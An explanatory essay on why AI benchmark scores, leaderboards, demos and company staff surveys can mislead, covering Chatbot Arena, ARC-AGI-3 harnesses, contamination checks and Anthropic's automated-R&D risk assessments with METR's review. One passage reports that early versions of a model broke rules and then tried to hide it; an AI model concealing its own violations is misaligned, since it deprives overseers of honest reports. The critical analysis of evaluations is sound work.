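Many people test each new model with a favourite set of prompts, or work with it for a day to see how it feels. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied this habit, which they call vibe-testing, in *From Feelings to Metrics*. Of 51 volunteers, almost all technical users, 82% said they had done it, and 86% said they had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They cared mainly about correctness, but 59% also judged clarity and 41% judged how well the answer fitted the way they work.

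A vibe check can measure things a benchmark misses, because the user chooses the tasks and the standard. For the same reason, its result may not hold for anyone else. Itzhak and colleagues tested this with 100 short programming problems. They rewrote each one to suit four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. A correct answer always beat an incorrect one, so preferences about style and usefulness mattered only when both models were right or both were wrong.

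For the beginner, GPT-5.1 won 9% of comparisons with the older GPT-4o on the original problems and 94% on the rewritten ones. Rewording the problems without tailoring them left its share at 8%, so rewording alone doesn't explain the reversal. Its share against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, also rose from 3% to 77%. GPT-5.1 tended to give a brief solution when the prompt asked for nothing more, while the smaller model explained its solution as a tutor would. A beginner would therefore have preferred the weaker model if they pasted in a bare exercise and the stronger one if they asked for an explanation.

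Real beginners might have judged differently. In a small check, people agreed with the language models on 89% of comparisons using the original problems, but the results for the tailored problems were inconclusive. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were also two of the three judges in the contest between them. The reversal is still good evidence that the prompt can affect which model wins, since the same judges scored both sets of problems.

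Old test prompts also become less reliable over time. If a user has posted a favourite riddle online, a later model may have been trained on it. A user who didn't save the old model's answers has only memory to compare with the new ones. Companies retire old versions, so saved answers may soon be the only record of what a model used to do.

### Blind voting

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, made blind comparisons popular. It shows users two unlabelled answers to the same prompt, asks them to pick the better one, and ranks models from large numbers of votes. Users therefore can't favour a famous brand or give one model an easier prompt.

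Voters can still prefer an answer because it is long or nicely laid out, especially if they don't know enough to check it. Three of the people behind Chatbot Arena, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, measured this in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). Their method can be written as

log(odds that A wins) = *a* − *b* + γ*d*,

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models, *d* measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. They added similar terms for headings, lists and bold type. The coefficient for length was about 0.25, roughly eight times the next largest. This means that a relative length advantage of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of winning by *e*^0.25, or about 1.28. Between two equally strong models, it would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

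Six points is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. When the team adjusted for style, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while larger ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Correcting for length also removes some real quality, because a longer answer sometimes wins by containing more useful information. The adjustment can't correct for a confident, well-written mistake that no voter notices. Hiding the models' names also doesn't stop AI companies from trying private variants on a voting site and publishing the best.

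### How to run a small test that is fair

A person choosing between two models doesn't need a leaderboard. Thirty tasks from their own work will tell them more, if they take a few precautions:

1. Choose the tasks before seeing any answers, and don't select them because one of the models did well or badly on them. Use different tasks, not thirty versions of one puzzle.
2. Write the scoring rule in advance. For code, it might be that the program passes a set of tests. For a letter, it might be that it contains four particular facts and is ready to send.
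3. Give both models the same prompts, each time in a fresh session, and write down the date, version and settings. To compare models, use the same harness for both. To choose between products, use each as it comes.
4. Run every task several times. GDELT Project suggests three to five runs, and counts a success only if most of them succeed. For benchmarks it would require all five to succeed, but a model that succeeds 80% of the time would pass that only 33% of the time. That is a good standard for work that must never fail, and a harsh one for work that somebody will check anyway.
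5. Have a friend or a short program remove the models' names and shuffle the answers before scoring them. It is worth slipping in a second set of answers from one of the models under a different label. If the scores for the two sets differ by as much as the scores for the two models, the test hasn't found a difference.
6. Keep every result, including the ones that look like flukes, and save the answers. They will be needed if the model seems worse in six months.

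Running each task several times makes its result more reliable, but thirty tasks run five times each are not equivalent to 150 different tasks. The comparison should count only the tasks where one model succeeded and the other failed. If there are nine of these, one model must win at least eight to meet the usual 5% standard. Two equal models would produce a split of seven to two or wider about 18% of the time.

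## AI companies' published scores and demonstrations

Before an AI company announces a model, its staff choose the tasks, rival models, prompts, number of attempts and harness for its tests, just as a user running a small test does. Unlike a careful user, they can look at the results before deciding what to publish, and they want the model to sell. A published score can therefore be correct and still give a poor idea of how the model compares with others.

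### Choosing the tests and the rivals

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 AI companies and research groups mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were used by only one company and 38.5% appeared with only one model. The most popular, AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. Someone comparing two new models will often find few tests that both companies reported.

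Companies also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but companies presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In other announcements, they listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Companies had also helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' scores.

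These figures don't prove that companies hide bad results. The 139 models include some that make images or video, which need different tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks were new in 2025, so other companies had little time to adopt them. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the longer technical documents where companies often publish more results. They conclude that benchmarks in announcements work as "flexible narrative devices". That may be right, but confirming it would require the scores that companies measured and chose not to publish.

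Outsiders can sometimes at least see that a score is missing. Chan noticed that OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had reported no result for its new model on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. Readers can't tell whether the model did badly or OpenAI had no result to report.

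The choice of rival can affect a comparison as much as the choice of test. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it reported a score of 84.9% on HumanEval, a coding test, against 67% for GPT-4. But the GPT-4 figure was a year old, and OpenAI had since released better versions. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Anthropic had copied OpenAI's published figures accurately and noted in a footnote that other researchers had obtained higher ones. The comparison was still unfair, although Chan, who had used both models, thought Claude 3 really was slightly better.

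### Prompts, attempts and time limits

OpenAI announced GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, compared with 86.8% for Claude 3 Opus. Of the models compared, only GPT-4o had been told to reason step by step. Without that instruction it scored 87.2%, according to Chan, which cuts its lead over Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption mentioned the prompt for GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had not received it.

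A company can also count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Willison noted that OpenAI reported a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" for GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark. If attempts are independent, the average success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 70%, since 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.992. It would be that low if every task were equally hard, and higher, up to 99.2%, if some tasks were much harder than others. By contrast, Anthropic averaged most of Claude Mythos Preview's scores over five attempts, which is closer to what a user would experience.

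Time limits affect the comparison too. Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets agents 89 tasks that they must complete by typing commands, and stops them when time runs out. Anthropic published enough figures in the Mythos Preview system card to compare that model with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in three ways:

| Conditions | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's reported score | 82% | 75.1% | 6.9 |
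| Anthropic's tests of both, normal limits | 82% | 68.3% | 13.7 |
| Anthropic's tests of both, corrected tasks and longer limits | 92.1% | 75.3% | 16.8 |

The gap more than doubles between the first row and the last. Anthropic used the longer limits because the normal ones penalise a model for running slowly and because some tasks were ambiguous. It also put the 82% in its main results table, with a warning that OpenAI had used a specialised harness for its score. But a company with different priorities could have defended any of the three comparisons.

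### Contamination

Only the company can search its own training data, so outsiders have to rely on its account of contamination, meaning test material that appears in that data. Anthropic handled contamination differently on three benchmarks for Mythos Preview. It left out one of them, MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images, because it had found a large fraction of the images in the training data and couldn't easily write equivalent new questions.

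Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's score on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, although most of the questions and answers were in the model's training data. It had rewritten 100 questions so that the correct answers changed, and Mythos Preview and two rival models all did better on the new versions than on the originals. This suggests that memorisation contributed little to the score. But because all three models improved, the new questions may have been slightly easier, which could hide a small effect of memorisation.

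Anthropic checked for memorisation in three versions of SWE-bench, a family of tests in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. It had a Claude model compare each solution with the official one and estimate the probability that it was memorised. Excluding the suspicious problems removed 8% to 15% of each test and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original leads ranged from 9.5 to 24.4 points, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that such detection is approximate, and the method can miss a solution that the model remembered but reworded.

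### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The harness made an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, gave the model's score as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that figure and a much lower one. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had tested the model in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

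| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model has to write down any information it will need in later turns. The adapted harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations to make room. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so a bigger budget does not explain the higher score.

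OpenAI had been arguing for this kind of test since July. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* objected that the standard harness lacked features that commercial products use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that harness discarded the reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison required the same settings for every company's model. It now publishes both kinds of score.

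The adapted score is more useful to a customer whose software keeps the model's reasoning between turns, while the standard score is more useful to someone who wants to compare models with the same minimal setup. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The same two features only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's much lower score, so Astra's near-perfect result also required a better model.

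The easiest mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, without harness labels. The first score is from the standard harness and the second is from the adapted one. With the standard harness for both, the score rises from about 8% to 63%, which is still a very large improvement.

In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions the special setup alongside the score. The model scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The adapted score had little room to rise, so the improvement over GPT-6 Astra shows mainly in the standard score, which rose by almost eight points.

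The harness can change which company is ahead. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a standard score of 79%, well above GPT-6.2 Astra's. But on ARC Prize's main list, Fable 5.2 has 97.72% and GPT-6.2 has 100%, so either company could truthfully advertise a win.

### o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released, and reported a score of over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When the public version came out the following April, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested it and published a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

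Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which is about four times its standard error. A score of 25% on the 180 problems in the earlier set means 45 solutions, and 10% on the 290 in Epoch's set means 29. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computation for each answer, or tested on a different selection of problems. *Nobody's Perfect* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, saying at the time that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". ARC Prize said that the public o3 was a different model from the earlier version it had tested.

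BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, which matched Epoch's result. So the company hadn't invented a score or concealed the weaker one. But people who remembered only "o3 scores 25%" expected too much of the product they could buy four months later. They needed to know which version of o3 had produced that score and how much computation it had used.

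The benchmark's funding added to the suspicion. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). This is a good reason for independent tests, but the gap between the two scores is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The argument over what o3 could do is now outdated, since OpenAI has reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of a newer version of FrontierMath.

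### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A company can also test several versions of a model and publish the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two unlabelled answers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. They found none from academic groups. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

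Chatbot Arena converts votes into ratings. On its scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52%.

To see how much luck could affect a rating, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They then entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that published only the higher rating in each pair would have gained several places, in the first case purely by luck.

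LMArena, which runs the site, argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the ratings of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. That is true, and it is why publishing the better rating is misleading. The margins were roughly 21 points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. By the best-of-many arithmetic given earlier, the highest rating among 27 identical entries with that much noise would be about 21 points too high on average.

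The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues' paper reports inconsistent results from its simulation, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena objected that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote on the published model.

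New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not the part that came from a real difference between the variants, such as a friendlier style that voters like. LMArena sees this as helping companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will learn to please Arena voters without improving their models for anyone else. In one experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits elsewhere. LMArena replied that the test has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

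New votes also can't help if the company releases a different version from the one people voted on. The Verge reported in April 2025 that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which was not the version the public could download.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine models itself. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, but they agree on the main facts. LMArena promised to disclose that companies may test several variants. It also promised that if a company tested more than ten at once, it would mark the resulting rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

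### Taking apart the Firefox figure

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a test of whether models could exploit security flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found and ran five attempts from each group, 250 in all. The model had to turn a flaw into control over a test program that imitated part of the browser, without its full defences. Anthropic published the results as charts, and two pages of an online guide to the card, *Firefox 147* and *Section 3*, give the percentages:

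| Model and test | Full success | Full or partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, all bugs | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Mythos Preview, all bugs | 72.4% | 84.0% |
| Mythos Preview, two bugs removed | 4.4% | 85.2% |

Almost every success in the main test relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had already fixed in the next version. Anthropic noticed this, ran the test again without those bugs and published both results.

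One commentator told readers that Opus 4.6 could turn a Firefox bug into something really harmful 1% of the time, and Mythos could do it 72% of the time. The percentages were about right, but 72.4% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and nearly all of those attempts used the same two bugs. The commentator mentioned neither the two bugs nor the missing defences, so a reader would probably conclude that Mythos Preview could exploit most of the bugs it was given. Across both tests, Mythos Preview used four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

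Quoting only the 4.4% would be just as misleading. Choosing the most promising bug was part of the task, and a real attacker would also choose the easiest way in. Mythos Preview did this reliably, while Opus 4.6 fully succeeded in only two of its 250 attempts under the same conditions. Even without the two bugs, Mythos Preview made at least partial progress in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. The test is good evidence of a large improvement over Opus 4.6. It doesn't show how often Mythos Preview would break into a fully defended, up-to-date browser, because Anthropic didn't test that here.

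### What happens when someone reruns the test

Companies' published scores can sometimes be closely reproduced by outsiders, even though companies have many ways to improve them. Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight companies on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and found no significant difference between its scores and the published ones. The largest gap was for Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 69.8% in Meta's test and 67% in Epoch's. For the Mistral model, Epoch had to use a score from a third party that the company had endorsed, and that score was lower than Epoch's own.

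Epoch divided each gap by the standard error of its own score:

*z* = (company's score − Epoch's score) / standard error.

Every value of *z* was within ±1, and only values beyond ±1.96 would have counted as significant. But the standard errors ranged from 2 to 3.2 points, so a gap had to be at least about four to six points to be significant. The test could miss smaller exaggerations, such as one of 1.5 points, which is how much GPT-4o gained from a better prompt.

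Of the seven companies that reported their own scores, six reported a higher figure than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1 point. The companies may therefore not have exaggerated, or may have exaggerated by up to about three points on average. Routine exaggeration by five or ten points is hard to reconcile with the data.

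This supports Chan's view that specific claims about scores are almost always correct, at least for one popular benchmark and companies' best models. It doesn't address the other complaints. If a model has memorised the questions, it will get the same inflated score when Epoch runs the test. Rerunning GPQA also doesn't show whether a company left out a different benchmark, compared its model with an outdated rival or used a harness that its customers don't have.

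### Staged and edited demonstrations

Videos of a model at work can be more persuasive than scores, and they are harder to check. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to talk aloud about drawings and objects as someone moved them in front of a camera. Google had given the model still images and written prompts. In a note under the video, Google said it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but it did not mention the still images. It confirmed that it had used them when Bloomberg asked.

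In March 2024 Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer, with a video meant to show Devin completing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. Carl Brown, a software developer, went through the footage and argued that Devin hadn't delivered what the client asked for and had spent time fixing errors in code it had written itself.

Both cases illustrate what to ask about a demonstration, though neither is a guide to what current models can do: whether the footage is continuous, what the model received, how many attempts the company made, and whether the result met the original request. Even with good answers, a demonstration shows only that the model produced the result at least once. The same is true of the circuit board and the completed tax form that OpenAI showed in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, and of the outputs in the Mythos Preview card that Anthropic's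 staff found striking or amusing.

Companies can also choose who tries the model first. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts had received early access but sceptics had not, and called this a sound marketing strategy that often misleads. He has long criticised the industry, but still thought Astra looked like a genuine advance.

### Whether a release is just advertising

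Some critics would treat everything a company publishes with a new model as advertising. Developing the model may have cost billions of dollars, and a good reception can bring in billions more from customers and investors. In these critics' view, the scores may well be true, but the company chose them to promote the model, so readers shouldn't expect a balanced account of its weaknesses. The announcements that Baack and colleagues studied fit this view. Among the 231 benchmarks, they found none that tested for bias, safety or resistance to manipulation.

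Defenders reply that companies also publish things that no ordinary advertiser would. Anthropic disclosed that early versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, broken rules and then tried to hide it. It also followed up early staff claims that the model had made major research contributions, and reported that the contributions were smaller than they had seemed or different in kind. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering most of this themselves.

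Critics can discount some of these examples because a warning that a model is dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and may excite investors as much as it worries regulators. This is a particular concern when the company withholds the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because few people can check the claim. But this objection doesn't apply to admissions that make a model look weaker or less trustworthy. For example, Anthropic gained no obvious publicity by removing two bugs from its Firefox test and reporting that full successes fell from 72.4% to 4.4%.

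The two sides are partly talking about different documents. The admissions are mostly in system cards, and the one for Mythos Preview is over 240 pages long. Baack and colleagues studied announcements, which far more people read. A company can be candid in its system cards and promotional in its announcements, and a commentator who reports only the most impressive number can give a promotional account of even a candid document.

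## AI companies' reports about their own staff and progress

System cards and risk reports also include what staff tell their employer about a model's abilities and how much faster it makes them work. Nobody outside the company can check these opinions by rerunning a test, and the company may rely on them when it decides how dangerous the model is.

### Why staff opinions have become important

AI companies try to work out whether their models can do AI research without people, because AI that builds better AI could improve faster than anyone can make it safe. This used to be easy to test, because a model that failed short research exercises clearly couldn't replace a researcher.

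Leading models now pass many of those exercises. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores had almost no room left to rise. METR, which measures the length of the tasks models can complete, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

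Once a model passes a test, a company needs other evidence to argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The model had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

Outsiders have little other evidence to compare with such surveys. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

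### What Anthropic has asked its staff

Anthropic has published results from several surveys, which asked different people different things:

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 | Reported a 50% gain in productivity from Claude |
| Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 16 | After follow-up, 15 thought the model less than 50% likely to match an entry-level researcher within three months, and one had not answered directly |
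| Mythos Preview, 2026 | 18 | One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher |
| Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | The median respondent estimated about 4 times as much output |

The figures in the last row come from gentic.news. The Mythos Preview system card also gives an average uplift of about 4 times compared with using no AI, and probably draws on the same survey. Another Anthropic system card gave a median of 2 times for heavy users and a mean of over 3, according to a thread that the user wunan quoted on LessWrong.

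The reported gains of 1.5, 2 and 4 probably rose partly because the models improved, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Heavy users aren't typical staff, and a few very high answers can pull the mean well above the median. For example, answers of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 8 have a median of 2 and a mean of 3.3. "Productivity" could also mean speed or value, and METR's wider survey of technical workers got higher answers for speed.

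The small surveys can't show a trend either. If the 18 respondents were a random sample, one vote out of 18 would be compatible with anywhere from 0.1% to 27% of staff holding that view. It also matters more whether the one person who disagreed was right than what share of the votes they made up.

### METR's review of the 16-person survey

The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months. Anthropic relied on the answers in the automated R&D section of its risk report. In May 2026 METR published a critical review of that section, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, including the survey's questions.

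The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% had to choose the same answer. If most respondents had 45% in mind, they saw an almost even chance that Anthropic would have such a model within three months, which is not a very low risk. Surveying more people would not have fixed this, because 160 answers of "under 50%" would leave the same range open.

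The wording also pointed towards a reassuring answer. Anthropic called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after a danger level in its safety policy, and told respondents that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached that level. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to mention the purpose, but suspected this framing would nudge people towards understating the model's capabilities.

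Five of the 16 respondents first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five to ask what they had meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly said that the model didn't meet it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

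An employee may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. METR found no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, though it saw only summaries of them. It considered the follow-up, the framing and the small sample minor issues, but it considered two others significant. The lowest answer covered a wide range, and METR doubted, given its 2025 trial, that people can judge how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that staff could say what a model would do with better elicitation when they had not used it for long.

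METR also questioned whether the survey measured the right thing. AI research could speed up enormously without full automation, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. A survey can rule out a complete replacement for a researcher without ruling out this kind of speed-up.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. Readers who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic could easily think that METR had endorsed the survey.

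### Incentives to overstate and to understate

A capability gain that impresses customers and investors can be unwelcome when the company has to decide whether a model has reached a danger level. Anthropic's February risk report said the company would have to write more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. Staff may have reason to overstate a model's abilities, since they can benefit from the company's success, and also to understate them, since they may want to release the model they have built.

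These incentives make it hard to correct for bias in the same way across everything a company publishes. The right correction depends on what decision a figure was meant to inform. A fourfold gain reported in an advertisement is probably too high, while an estimate just below a safety threshold may be too low.

Anthropic published an estimate of the second kind in August 2026. In its public risk report, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. The central estimate there was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators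 implied a factor of 1.97.

Both "less than 2" and "roughly 2" describe 1.97 correctly, but the wording mattered because 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when its models' overall capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and when automated research could plausibly explain the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

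In a securities filing that November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic or see the unredacted findings. This doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone in August, but it shows why a reader would want to know an estimate's range as well as whether its central value is above or below the threshold.

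### From four times the output to faster progress

Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that it took the fourfold productivity figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience. But it estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40 times. Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

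Greenblatt began by defining the gain. Imagine that Anthropic could give up all its AI tools and in return have every employee do *L* hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The value of *L* at which the company would be indifferent to the exchange is what he calls *serial labour acceleration*. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster staff don't supply any more of it. He therefore estimates the speed of research on algorithms as

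research speed = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *C* is how many times more computing power the experiments get. If *L* is 4 and *C* stays at 1, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster research does not change. The pace of overall progress is then

(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3,

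or about 1.75 times what it would have been.

Greenblatt and Anthropic therefore agree that a fourfold gain would not double progress, but they disagree about how close it would come. By his formula, doubling takes an *L* of about 5.3, compared with Anthropic's 40 or so. He is unsure of the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, with the rest going to computing power. The choice makes a large difference to the speed of overall progress:

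| Labour acceleration | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

If a 40-fold acceleration in labour only doubled progress, the labour exponent would have to be about 0.25, which is below Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt acknowledges that his formula may not hold for increases that large. But unless labour matters much less than he thinks, Anthropic's estimate makes sense only if the survey measured something other than labour acceleration.

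Staff may have been thinking of how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they took on only because of AI. In that case, a fourfold answer can be true even if *L* is much lower. Greenblatt guessed that *L* was 1.55, which the same formula converts to progress about 1.2 times as fast. He had low confidence in this guess, and thought that well-informed Anthropic staff would also put *L* closer to 1.5 than to 4.

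He wrote that if he came to believe in a real fourfold acceleration, his median forecast for the automation of coding would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years. Almost the only direct public evidence on whether the acceleration was real was a survey about a model that outsiders could not use, and Anthropic had not published the survey's wording.

### Claims that shrank when Anthropic checked them

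Anthropic followed up on early staff claims about Mythos Preview and found that the model's research contributions were real but less impressive than the staff had claimed. This is some of the best evidence that staff can be too impressed by a new model, because the company could look at the work itself.

Anthropic added that it had looked into positive claims, which introduces a selection effect. Suppose staff describe ten equally useful contributions, five too generously and five too harshly. If the company checks only those called major, every claim it checks will turn out to be overstated, even though staff are right on average. The company would also miss any contribution that nobody had noticed. The follow-up is a good reason to wait before believing an early report of a breakthrough, but it doesn't measure how much staff exaggerate in general.

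Anthropic's follow-up to the 16-person survey had the same weakness, because it re-questioned only people who had rated Opus 4.6 highly. Most of them lowered their answers. Some of those who chose "unlikely" might have raised theirs if Anthropic had questioned them too.

A company can avoid favoring claims that attract attention by checking a fixed set of cases. Anthropic did something like this when it compared models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These figures depend on who decided which step was better, and how, but not on anyone's memory or enthusiasm.

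### How much code AI writes

AI companies also publish counts, which sound more solid than opinions. In mid-2026, Anthropic said that Claude was writing 80% of its code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) and that the code contributed per engineer had risen eightfold. By September the share was over 90%, and in the third quarter each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026).

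At that rate an engineer produces a year's worth of 2024 code in about eight days, but nobody at Anthropic suggests that the company's research has sped up that much. According to tokenfeed, Anthropic said that even the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the true gain. The company believed the true gain was somewhat below the fourfold gain its staff had reported.

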